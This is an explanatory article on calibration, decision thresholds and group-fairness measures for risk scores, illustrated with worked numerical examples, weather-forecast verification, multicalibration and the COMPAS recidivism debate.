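# Calibration, decision thresholds and group fairness

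## Scores, thresholds and measures of group fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat different groups of people fairly. The predictions are usually scores, numbers that a model assigns to each person. Most users read a score as the probability of some outcome, such as a borrower repaying a loan, a defendant committing another crime or a patient having a disease. The decision also needs a threshold, the score at or above which the lender lends, the judge detains or the doctor orders a test.

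A score is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among people with a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome. Anyone with the scores and outcomes can check this without knowing what the scores are used for. Error rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants a bank rejects or of harmless defendants a court detains, also depend on the threshold used to make the decision.

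Researchers in educational testing worked with similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. The subject drew much wider attention in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, produced more false alarms among black defendants than among white ones. Critics replied that the score was calibrated for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two sides relied on different, precisely defined measures.

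There are practical reasons to judge a score separately from the decisions that follow it. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that a model's developers may not know the threshold, and that it may change later. Any measure computed from decisions also depends on an assumption about which mistakes are worse. And when a doctor or judge reads the score and then uses their own judgment, there may be no fixed rule to evaluate.

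### Calibration

Let S be a person's score, and let Y be 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 if not. The score is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

Calibration describes everyone who shares a score as a group. The people at 0.3 may differ in ways the model cannot detect, and *Classification* warns against reading a calibrated score as the probability for a particular person.

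Calibration within groups asks for the same match in each group g separately:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s.

Calibration within groups is a stricter requirement than overall calibration. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a score of 0.5, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have the outcome. Half of the 200 have it, so the score is calibrated overall at that value, but it is ten percentage points too low for the men and ten too high for the women. A decision maker who noticed would have a reason to treat men and women with the same score differently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, defend calibration within groups because it removes that incentive by making a score mean the same risk whatever the person's group. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure failures of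 calibration within groups by the difference between the groups' outcome rates at each score, which is 20 percentage points in this example, and argue that a larger gap is a more serious unfairness.

Some authors use "calibration" for a weaker condition, under which outcome rates at each score are equal across groups but need not equal the score itself. Chouldechova defines it this way, which suits COMPAS because its scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities. The weaker condition is also called "sufficiency" or "matching conditional frequencies". It differs little from the strict one mathematically, since *Classification* proves that if two groups have the same outcome rate at every score, replacing each score with that rate makes the scores calibrated within groups. But the difference can be large for people who use the scores, because even scores that rank people in reverse order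 of risk can meet the weaker condition. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a score equal to one minus the true risk, which is highest for the safest people but still has equal outcome rates across groups at each value. From here on, "calibration within groups" means the strict version.

A calibrated score can still be a bad one. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. Petersen and colleagues note that a model which gives everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated, although it cannot distinguish between members of the same group. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could exploit this by scoring applicants on neighbourhood alone and ignoring their income and credit history. As long as majority and minority applicants in each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated,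 and the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

### Measures that contain a threshold

Now let a decision maker select everyone whose score is at least t. Selection may be welcome, as with a loan, or unwelcome, as with detention. Four rates describe the result in any group:

- The selection rate, P(S ≥ t), is the share of the group whose score reaches the threshold.
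- The false positive rate, P(S ≥ t | Y = 0), is the share whose score reaches the threshold among people without the outcome.
- The false negative rate, P(S < t | Y = 1), is the share whose score falls below the threshold among people with the outcome. The true positive rate is one minus this.
- The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t), is the share who have the outcome among people whose score reaches the threshold.

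The common measures of group fairness require one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The paper also proposed a looser measure, equal opportunity, for favourable outcomes such as repaying a loan. Equal opportunity requires people who would repay to have the same chance of selection in every group, but it allows false positive rates to differ.

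The term "predictive parity" has two uses. Some authors require only equal positive predictive values across groups. Others, including Benger and Ligett (2026) in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, also require equal outcome rates among the people who were not selected. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) trace both uses through the literature in *Fairness Metrics*.

Which error causes harm depends on what the score predicts. When a score predicts repayment, a false negative means a creditworthy person is denied a loan, while for a score that predicts crime, a false positive means someone is jailed who would not have committed one.

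The threshold t appears in the formulas for all four rates but in neither formula for calibration. An auditor who has only the scores and the outcomes can therefore report on calibration, but needs a threshold to report a false positive rate. A decision maker who can assign a loss to each kind of error can derive the threshold from those losses.

### Two groups and three threshold rules

A small example shows how much the rates can change while the score stays calibrated. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and the model gives only three scores, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In group A, 500 people score 0.2, 300 score 0.5 and 200 score 0.8. In group B, the numbers are 200, 300 and 500. The score is calibrated within both groups, so in group A the outcome occurs for 100 of the 500 people who score 0.2, 150 of the 300 who score 0.5 and 160 of the 200 who score 0.8. The total is 410 people, a base rate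 of 41%. The same calculation for group B gives 590 people, or 59%.

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, 190 of the 590 people in A without the outcome reach the threshold (150 who score 0.5 and 40 who score 0.8), so the false positive rate is 32%. In B, 250 of the 410 people without the outcome reach it, so the rate is 61%. The table shows the same calculation for a threshold of 0.8 and for separate thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B.

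| | 0.5 for both | 0.8 for both | 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | A 50%, B 80% | A 20%, B 50% | A 50%, B 50% |
| False positive rate | A 32%, B 61% | A 7%, B 24% | A 32%, B 24% |
| False negative rate | A 24%, B 7% | A 61%, B 32% | A 24%, B 32% |
| Positive predictive value | A 62%, B 69% | A 80%, B 80% | A 62%, B 80% |
| Outcome rate at scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | 20%, 50%, 80% in both | 20%, 50%, 80% in both | 20%, 50%, 80% in both |

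A decision maker who uses a single threshold treats any two people with the same score alike, but the false positive rates still differ widely. This is because the rates include everyone beyond the threshold, and group B has more people far beyond it. Economists and statisticians call this infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel use it to argue that we should expect unequal error rates from an accurate score when the groups' distributions of risk differ, so the inequality alone is poor evidence of a biased model. The example supports this last point. The model's scores are accurate for group B, but a reader could not tell this from the false positive rates of 32% and 61% alone.

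Two groups can have different positive predictive values even when a score means the same thing in both. The positive predictive value is the outcome rate among the people selected, so it averages over all the scores at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, most of the 500 people selected in A have a score of 0.5 and most of the 800 in B have a score of 0.8, so the positive predictive values are 62% and 69%. Benger and Ligett stress that this happens even when each score is the true probability. The two values agree at a threshold of 0.8 only because just one score is at or above it. The stricter form of predictive parity still fails at that threshold, since 31% of the unselected people in A have the outcome, compared with 38% in B.

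The rule with group-specific thresholds selects half of each group, which achieves demographic parity. It also reverses the gap in false positive rates, so that group A now has the higher rate. In each group, 300 people score 0.5 and have the same 50% chance of the outcome, but the rule selects all 300 in A and none in B.

Some differences between the groups are already in the scores before a threshold is applied. Among people without the outcome, the average score is 0.32 in A and 0.46 in B. Among people with it, the averages are 0.54 and 0.68. Kleinberg and colleagues call equality of these averages across groups "balance", and they proved that a score calibrated within groups can have both kinds of balance only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Equalized odds and demographic parity also have score-level versions. If the distribution of scores among people with the same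 outcome is identical in both groups, any single threshold applied to both groups satisfies equalized odds.

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, with one curve for each group. The score determines the curve, and each threshold corresponds to a point on it. In the example, group A's curve has points at a false positive rate of 7% with a true positive rate of 39%, and at 32% with 76%. Group B's points are 24% with 68%, and 61% with 93%. None of these points coincide, so no pair of thresholds gives equalized odds here unless the decision maker selects everyone or no one, or adds randomness to the decisions.

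### Group bonuses and group-specific thresholds

An institution that wants different results for two groups can also keep one threshold t and change the scores. Suppose it adds a bonus b to the score S of everyone in group A. A member of A is then selected when S + b ≥ t, or equivalently when S ≥ t − b, so the bonus has the same effect as lowering A's threshold by b. With a bonus of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.8, the people in A who score 0.5 rise to 0.8 and pass, those who score 0.2 rise to 0.5 and fail, and group B is unaffected. This rule selects exactly the people in the table's last column.

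Any pair of thresholds can be replaced by a bonus and a common threshold, and any adjustment that preserves the order of scores within each group can be replaced by a pair of thresholds. Hardt and colleagues construct a case where the best available predictor fails equalized odds. Shifting that predictor by a fixed amount that depends on the group gives a score that satisfies equalized odds at every threshold, and they show that keeping the original score and shifting the thresholds instead gives the same decisions.

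The bonus makes group A's scores miscalibrated. Members of A with an adjusted score of 0.8 have the outcome half the time, compared with 80% of the time for members of B with the same score, and A's top scorers have a "probability" of 1.1. Group-specific thresholds produce the same decisions but leave the published score calibrated. An argument about whether a bonus is fair is therefore an argument about thresholds, even if the institution describes the bonus as a change to its model. An adjustment does improve the model if it corrects an error. For example, if members of A with a score of 0.5 had the outcome 80% of the time, adding 0.3 would correct the score. A correction brings scores closer to the observed outcome rates, while a bonus moves them away, so outcome data can be used to distinguish the two.

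Writers sometimes confuse properties of the score with properties of the group selected by thresholding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a score that is calibrated by construction in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Setting a separate threshold for each group equalizes the error rates, but group B's positive predictive value falls from 68.5% to 53.9% and overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%. The text describes this as a loss of "calibration and accuracy". Accuracy does fall, and a "high-risk" label means less for members of B, which is a loss for users who see only the label. But the score itself has not changed and is still just as well calibrated.

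### Calibration belongs to a model and a population

Calibration does not depend on the threshold, but it depends on the population as well as the model, because its definition refers to outcome rates in a population. The same model can be calibrated in one hospital, city or decade and badly miscalibrated in another.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk between 2001 and 2011. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. Over that period, the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients had become older, and surgery and the care around it had improved in ways the model didn't account for. The model's ability to rank patients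 by risk showed no steady decline. The usual measure of ranking, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. A revised model, EuroSCORE II, followed in 2012, and *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* reports that researchers have recently developed a third version to recalibrate the predictions again.

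A model's calibration can vary between places as well as over time. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* reports a ranking measure close to 0.8 in every test of a model for this lung disease. A statistic that is zero when predictions are right on average was 0.28 on newer data and 0.46 in London, so the model predicted too few cases. In the North East of England it was almost exactly zero, though with a wide margin of error. Van Calster and colleagues also find that calibration is more fragile than ranking across clinical models generally, and they recommend checking a model locally before using it and monitoring it afterwards. Using a model can also make its scores too high, if doctors act on high scores and prevent some of the outcomes.

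A model can stay calibrated when the population changes. If group A's mix of scores gradually came to match group B's, and the outcome rate at each score stayed the same, the model would remain calibrated, but the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 would rise from 32% to 61%. Calibration fails when the outcome rate at a given score changes, as it did for heart surgery.

Such a change can also affect one group but not another. Suppose the outcome becomes rarer in group B, so that only half the people there with a score of 0.8 now have it, while nothing changes in group A. A decision maker who keeps a single threshold of 0.8 will still select those people in B, whose risk is now 50%, but not people in A with the same risk. The two groups now face different thresholds of actual risk, although nobody decided that they should.

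## Weather forecasts and users with different thresholds

A weather service issues one probability of rain to everyone, without knowing what each person will do with it. Some users should act on a 10% chance and others should wait for 70%. Meteorologists were checking calibration, which they usually call "reliability", decades before the debate about algorithmic fairness.

### The cost-loss rule

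Suppose a user can pay C for protection that prevents a loss L if it rains. C is less than L, since otherwise nobody would buy protection. A user who buys protection pays C whether or not it rains, while an unprotected user loses L if it rains and nothing otherwise.

If the probability of rain is p, protecting costs C and not protecting costs pL on average. Protecting is cheaper when C < pL, or

p > C/L.

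The user's threshold is therefore the ratio of the cost to the loss. *Predictability and economic value* traces this model back to work by Ångström in 1922. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. The user should take it whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

A market trader and a roofing contractor read the same forecast of a 30% chance of rain. The trader can cover the stock for $20, and the contractor can postpone a job at a loss of $60. Rain would do $100 of damage to uncovered stock or an open roof, so going without protection costs either of them $30 on average. The trader, whose threshold is 0.2, should cover the stock, while the contractor, whose threshold is 0.6, should go ahead with the job.

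Over 1,000 days, the service forecasts a 10% chance of rain on 600 days, 30% on 200 days and 70% on 200 days. Because it is calibrated, it rains on 60, 60 and 140 of those days, respectively. The trader covers the stock at 30% and 70%, which includes 200 of the 740 dry days, a false positive rate of 27%. The contractor postpones only at 70%, for a false positive rate of 8%. Their false negative rates are 23% and 46%, respectively. These rates differ only because protection costs the two different amounts, though someone who saw only the rates might think they had used different forecasts.

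### Taking a forecast at face value

A user who sees only the forecast can do no better than choose one action for each forecast value. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on a share f of the days with a forecast of f, so on those days protecting costs C a day and not protecting costs fL a day on average. A user following the cost-loss rule takes the cheaper option. This holds for every f, so no other strategy based on the forecast alone has a lower average cost, whatever C and L are. Users therefore have no reason to adjust the forecast, and the service doesn't need to know their thresholds.

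This result assumes that the user knows nothing beyond the forecast. A trader who can also see dark clouds may do better by adjusting it. An applicant's group can give a lender similar extra information, unless the score is calibrated within groups. If it is, and errors cost the same in both groups, the lender's best rule is to use the same threshold for both.

Miscalibration harms only some users. Suppose the service forecasts a 90% chance of rain on the 200 days when the chance is really 70%. The trader and the contractor would protect themselves on those days anyway, so they lose nothing. But a user who pays $80 to avoid a $100 loss buys protection, although going without it would cost only $70 a day on average. The error harms only users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9.

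### How well calibrated rain forecasts are

To measure calibration, researchers group past forecasts by their stated probability and count how often it rained in each group. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early table of 85 forecasts. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, but it fell on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had given 80% or more. Results were better by the 1970s. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American programmes that forecasters could state precipitation probabilities reliably.

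Later studies found large differences between providers and between parts of the probability scale. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim checked about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American locations from 2004 to 2006. Forecasts between 40% and 90% for the next few days were well calibrated, but when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. They suspected the forecasters' software, which changed the probability to match when a forecaster edited a verbal description such as "partly cloudy". It apparently treated all chances below 30% as equally dry.

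Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million forecasts from 734 stations between 2008 and 2010. When the Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 84% of the time, more often than after its one-day forecasts of 80%. Bickel and colleagues remark that someone planning a picnic may not care about this difference, but an electricity company might. Among the one-day forecasts of the National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster, only those of 10% and 90% passed a strict statistical test, although those of 20% and 30% came close. With so many forecasts, the test detects small errors. Bickel and colleagues thought raising the middle forecasts by five percentage points would fix much of the problem.

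Some of the errors came from The Weather Channel's policy of avoiding 50% forecasts, which it believed the public would read as an admission of ignorance. But it rained in only about 22% of the forecast periods, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual.

Current systems use machine learning to turn the output of a weather simulation into probabilities. Hamill (2026), in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, tested a small neural network on American weather from 2025. When the network gave a probability near 90%, it rained about 90% of the time. A simpler method treated each hour's rain as independent of the next, and at a lead time of 12 hours its forecasts near 90% came true only about 77% of the time. *Radar Maxima* (2025) compared forecasts with observations at 399 stations in 2024 and found that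 raw probabilities from a high-resolution model were much too high. Statistical correction removed only part of the excess.

### Brier's score and Murphy's decomposition

A service that forecasts the base rate every day is calibrated but uninformative, like the model that gives everyone their group's base rate. It rained on 260 of the 1,000 days in the example, so the forecast would always be 26%. The trader would cover the stock every day and the contractor would never postpone a job. The table compares their total costs under this forecast, the earlier forecasts and perfect foresight.

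| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Trader's cost | Contractor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% every day | Yes | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| 10%, 30% or 70% | Yes | $14,000 | $24,000 |
| 0% or 100%, always right | Yes | $5,200 | $15,600 |

Brier wanted a measure that gave credit for informative forecasts without tempting forecasters to state something they did not believe. The Brier score, in its usual modern form, is the average of (f − y)², where y is 1 if it rained and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but announces f, the expected score is

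q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the term (f − q)², which is smallest when f = q, so honesty is the best strategy. Statisticians call any score with this property "proper". Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score. On that scale, ten real forecasts in the 1950 paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

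Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Let wₖ be the share of days with forecast fₖ, let oₖ be the share of those days on which it rained, and let ō be the base rate. Then

- reliability = Σ wₖ(oₖ − fₖ)², which is zero for calibrated forecasts and grows as they become less calibrated;
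- resolution = Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)², which is larger when the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones;
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō), which depends only on the weather.

In the example, uncertainty is 0.192 for every forecaster. The constant forecast of 26% has a reliability term of zero and no resolution, so it scores 0.192. The forecasts of 10%, 30% and 70% have a resolution of 0.054, which lowers their score to 0.138. Replacing the 70% forecast with 90% adds 0.008 to the reliability term and leaves resolution unchanged. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every proper score has a similar decomposition, so the distinction between calibration and informativeness applies beyond Brier's formula.

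Siegert also shows that the reliability term equals the improvement in the Brier score from replacing each forecast with the observed frequency of rain when that forecast was given. The replacement repairs calibration but adds no information. Zhu and Ebert say more generally that statistical correction can always improve the reliability of forecasts but not their resolution. For example, correcting the 90% forecasts from Hamill's simpler method would lower them to about 77%, and the method could then rarely produce a justified forecast above that. The neural network could give accurate forecasts of 90% because it used information about how rain in one hour related to rain in the next.

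In the data of Bickel and colleagues, differences in resolution mattered much more than miscalibration. For the National Weather Service, the resolution term was about ten times the reliability term. Its one-day forecasts in the cool season reduced the Brier score by 47% compared with always forecasting the base rate, and its three-day forecasts by 33%. The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead scored worse than the base rate because their probabilities were often too close to 0 or 1.

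### Dawid's well-calibrated forecaster

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid asked what forecasters should believe about their own calibration. He considered a forecaster whose beliefs are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next. Someone then picks days to test, using a rule that can depend on anything known when each forecast was made, but not on that day's outcome. The rule might pick every day with a forecast near 30%, or every day that follows a wet one.

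Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain of passing any such test if the test set keeps growing. That is, the forecaster must believe with probability one that the gap between the average forecast and the share of wet days will shrink to zero. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, each day's error has an expected value of zero, so the errors should average out over time.

Dawid thought this result was a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that they think the maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and over many days 80% of the maximums exceed it. Most people would start naming higher temperatures. This kind of recalibration is incoherent, because coherent beliefs already include a response to every possible history and rule out lasting miscalibration in advance. Dawid concluded that forecasters should recalibrate anyway,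 treating their own beliefs as tentatively as they would treat a statistical system. Joseph Kadane replied in a published comment that nobody could specify beliefs about every possible future in the way the theorem assumes, and that no finite run of errors can contradict a claim about the infinite long run. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled a question Dawid's article had left open by proving that no coherent forecaster can have beliefs that guarantee calibration whatever happens.

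Dawid's test sets can also expose uninformative forecasts. A constant forecast of the base rate passes a test on all days together. But if wet days tend to follow wet days, this forecast fails a test on the days after rain, because more of those days are wet than the base rate implies. A forecaster who has to pass both tests must use the previous day's weather.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration applies this idea to groups of people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed it as a protection against discrimination. It requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. The collection could include women, people over 60, residents of one district and women over 60 in that district. For each group g and score s, the condition is

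|P(Y = 1 | S = s, person in g) − s| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. In practice the condition exempts combinations of group and score that contain too few people to matter.

The algorithm repeatedly finds and corrects violations:

1. Give everyone the same score, such as 0.5.
2. Take a group and a score, and compare the average outcome with the average score among the group's members who have roughly that score.
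3. If the gap is larger than α, add it to the scores of those people, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat with the new scores until no group has a gap larger than α at any score.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a model forecasts a 30% chance of rain on 400 occasions, divided equally between coast and inland and between winter and summer. It rains on 50 of the 100 occasions on the coast in winter, 30 on the coast in summer, 30 inland in winter and 10 inland in summer. The total is 120, so the forecasts are calibrated overall. But it rains on 40% of the coastal occasions and 20% of the inland ones, so the algorithm changes the forecasts to match. Next it checks the winter occasions with a forecast of 40%. It rained on half of them, so the algorithm raises those forecasts to 50%. After similar corrections to the rest, the forecasts are 50% for the coast in winter, 30% for the coast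 in summer and inland in winter, and 10% for inland in summer.

The process must end, because every correction reduces the mean squared difference between the scores and the true probabilities. Correcting a share m of the cases by an amount d reduces this difference by md². The coastal correction changed the scores of half of the cases by 0.1, which reduced the difference by 0.005. Each correction is larger than α and affects more than a minimum share of cases, and the difference cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited.

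Hébert-Johnson and colleagues bound the number of people needed in the data by a multiple of

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 γ^1.5),

where γ is the share of the population in the smallest group. Adding groups is cheap, since going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the bound. Precision is expensive, because halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about 45. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by almost three. Computing time also rises in proportion to the number of groups, so a million groups take a thousand times as long as a thousand.

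### Omniprediction

The cost-loss rule lets each user turn the same forecast into a decision, but that decision can be poor if the forecast is uninformative. If the forecast is always 26%, the trader could probably save money by ignoring it and watching a barometer. An omnipredictor guarantees that no user will regret relying on it instead of a simple rule such as following the barometer.

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan et al., 2021) starts with a set of loss functions and a class of rules that users might otherwise follow. A loss function measures how bad each action is for each possible outcome. The user converts the score s into the action k(s) that would have the lowest expected loss if s were the true probability. The predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function in the set, these actions do almost as well as the best rule in the class. Developers usually train a separate model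 for each loss function, but they can train an omnipredictor once and let users choose a loss function from the set later.

The paper proved that a predictor which is multicalibrated with respect to the rules in the class is an omnipredictor for all convex loss functions that do not change too steeply. A trader who can cover any fraction of the stock has such a loss function, because the cost is linear in the fraction covered. In the proof, multicalibration means that a rule's actions are almost uncorrelated with the outcome among cases with the same score, so varying the action from case to case gains almost nothing. For a convex loss, replacing the rule's varied actions with their average therefore raises the expected loss only slightly, if at all. Since k(s) is the best single action for everyone with the score, it does at least as well as that average.

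Multicalibration needs a lot of data, so later researchers looked for weaker conditions. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) recounts that ordinary calibration combined with multiaccuracy can be enough. Multiaccuracy requires errors to average out within each group across all scores, rather than at each score separately. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) restates this result, which also covers non-convex losses, and extends omniprediction to losses that depend on information about the individual. For example, a court might treat detaining someone who cares for children as more harmful.

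The guarantee covers only the rules in the class. If none of those rules uses a barometer, a user who has one may still do better than the omnipredictor.

### Measuring miscalibration by the loss it causes

The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the scores and the observed frequencies. It doesn't measure whether the gaps change anyone's decision. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, propose "calibration decision loss", which measures how much better a user could do by recalibrating the predictions before acting on them. They take the largest improvement over all decision tasks whose payoffs lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. If the calibration decision loss is 0.01, no user with payoffs in that range could gain more than 0.01 on average by recalibrating the predictions instead of trusting them. *Calibration through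 the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) also defines the loss for a single task, such as deciding whether to take an umbrella.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a service uses 100 forecast values equally often, and it rains one percentage point more often than each value implies. The expected calibration error is 0.01. A cost-loss user has only one threshold, so the error changes the user's decision for at most one of the 100 values. That value is forecast on 1% of days, and a wrong decision on those days costs an average of at most 1% of L, so the average cost over all days is at most 0.0001 of L. A single large error can affect a user much more. When the service said 90% on the 200 days with a 70% chance, the average gap over the 1,000 days was 0.04, and a user with a threshold just below 0.9 lost almost 0.04 of L a day.

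Calibration decision loss is also easier to control than calibration error when forecasts arrive one after another. Hu and Wu give an algorithm that keeps the expected decision loss after T forecasts within a constant multiple of log(T)/√T. Halving that bound takes somewhat more than four times as many forecasts. Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no algorithm can guarantee an expected calibration error that shrinks faster than T^−0.472, which is slower than Hu and Wu's rate in the long run. However, a constant forecast of the base rate has no calibration decision loss, because a user cannot improve it by recalibrating. The measure covers losses from trusting a forecast, but not losses from a lack of information. Omniprediction addresses the latter by comparing the forecast with other rules.

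Other researchers restrict the measure to make it practical. When a model gives almost everyone a different score, there are too few outcomes at each score to tell which recalibration would help. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) therefore considers only recalibrations from a chosen family and studies which families make the measure tractable. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) study predictions with more than two possible outcomes, such as rain, snow or dry weather. They limit the number of actions available to each decision maker and show that an algorithm can then efficiently check and correct any predictor. For decision makers within that limit, the corrected predictions give guarantees similar to those of full calibration.

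## The COMPAS score and its unequal error rates

People who use a weather forecast choose their own thresholds and bear the consequences of their own mistakes. When a court uses a risk score, the court chooses the threshold, and its mistakes can harm defendants. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 using more than 100 facts, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

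ProPublica's article opens with two people arrested for petty theft. A black 18-year-old woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8, while a white 41-year-old man who had shoplifted and had a conviction for armed robbery scored 3. Two years later, the man was in prison for another theft and the woman had no new charges. This pair is weak evidence of bias, because many people who don't reoffend get high values even from an accurate score. In Broward, about a quarter of the defendants with scores of 8 to 10 had no new arrest within two years. The article's stronger evidence was the pattern of errors across thousands of defendants.

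### ProPublica's error rates

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. The reporters counted an arrest for a new crime within two years as reoffending.

Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica set its threshold at 5 because Northpointe wrote in its guide for practitioners that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

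| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

With a threshold of 8, the false positive rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap in percentage points was about half as large, but the ratio of the rates rose from two to three.

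According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and positive predictive values in the table are therefore too high. The mistake hardly changes the error rates. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who were not rearrested, so extra reoffenders don't affect it. The false negative rate is calculated only from people who were rearrested, and adding more of them doesn't change it if their scores are typical of that group.

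### The replies from Northpointe and from Flores and colleagues

Northpointe replied that the score was equally predictive for both races, citing the similar positive predictive values. According to ProPublica, the company said the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". An official who sees a score of 7 wants to know how often people with such scores reoffend. The false positive rate is measured among people who do not reoffend, and the official can't yet tell who they are. But the rate matters to those people, because it is their chance of getting the harmful label. ProPublica stood by its findings.

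In September 2016, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, criticized ProPublica's investigation on several grounds. Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not people awaiting trial. The score gives probabilities for three risk categories, but ProPublica had turned it into a yes-or-no prediction. ProPublica had also ignored the accepted standard for bias in educational and psychological tests, which is whether a given score predicts the same outcome in each group.

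Flores and colleagues applied that standard to 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. In the low-, medium- and high-risk categories, 29%, 53% and 73% of white defendants were rearrested, compared with 35%, 56% and 75% of black defendants. The score also ranked defendants about equally well within each race. Adding race to a statistical model that already contained the score, age and sex did not significantly improve its predictions. Because the model adjusted for age and sex, it did not quite test calibration, which compares everyone with the same score regardless of age or sex, but the small gaps within each category support the same conclusion. The gaps were wider for violent offences, for which police rearrested 38% of high-risk white defendants and 47% of high-risk black defendants.

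Their reanalysis also confirms the disparity that ProPublica found. They recommended calculating error rates at thresholds of both 5 and 8. At 5, the false positive rate was 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants; at 8, the rates were 14% and 5%. They treated the lower rates at 8 as a reason to doubt ProPublica's conclusion, but the rate for black defendants at that threshold was still almost three times the rate for white defendants.

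### Outcomes at each score

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, compared reoffending rates for white and black defendants at each of the ten scores. At a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended, and the rates were similar at the other scores. The score also helped predict reoffending, since 22% of defendants who scored 1 reoffended, compared with 81% of those who scored 10.

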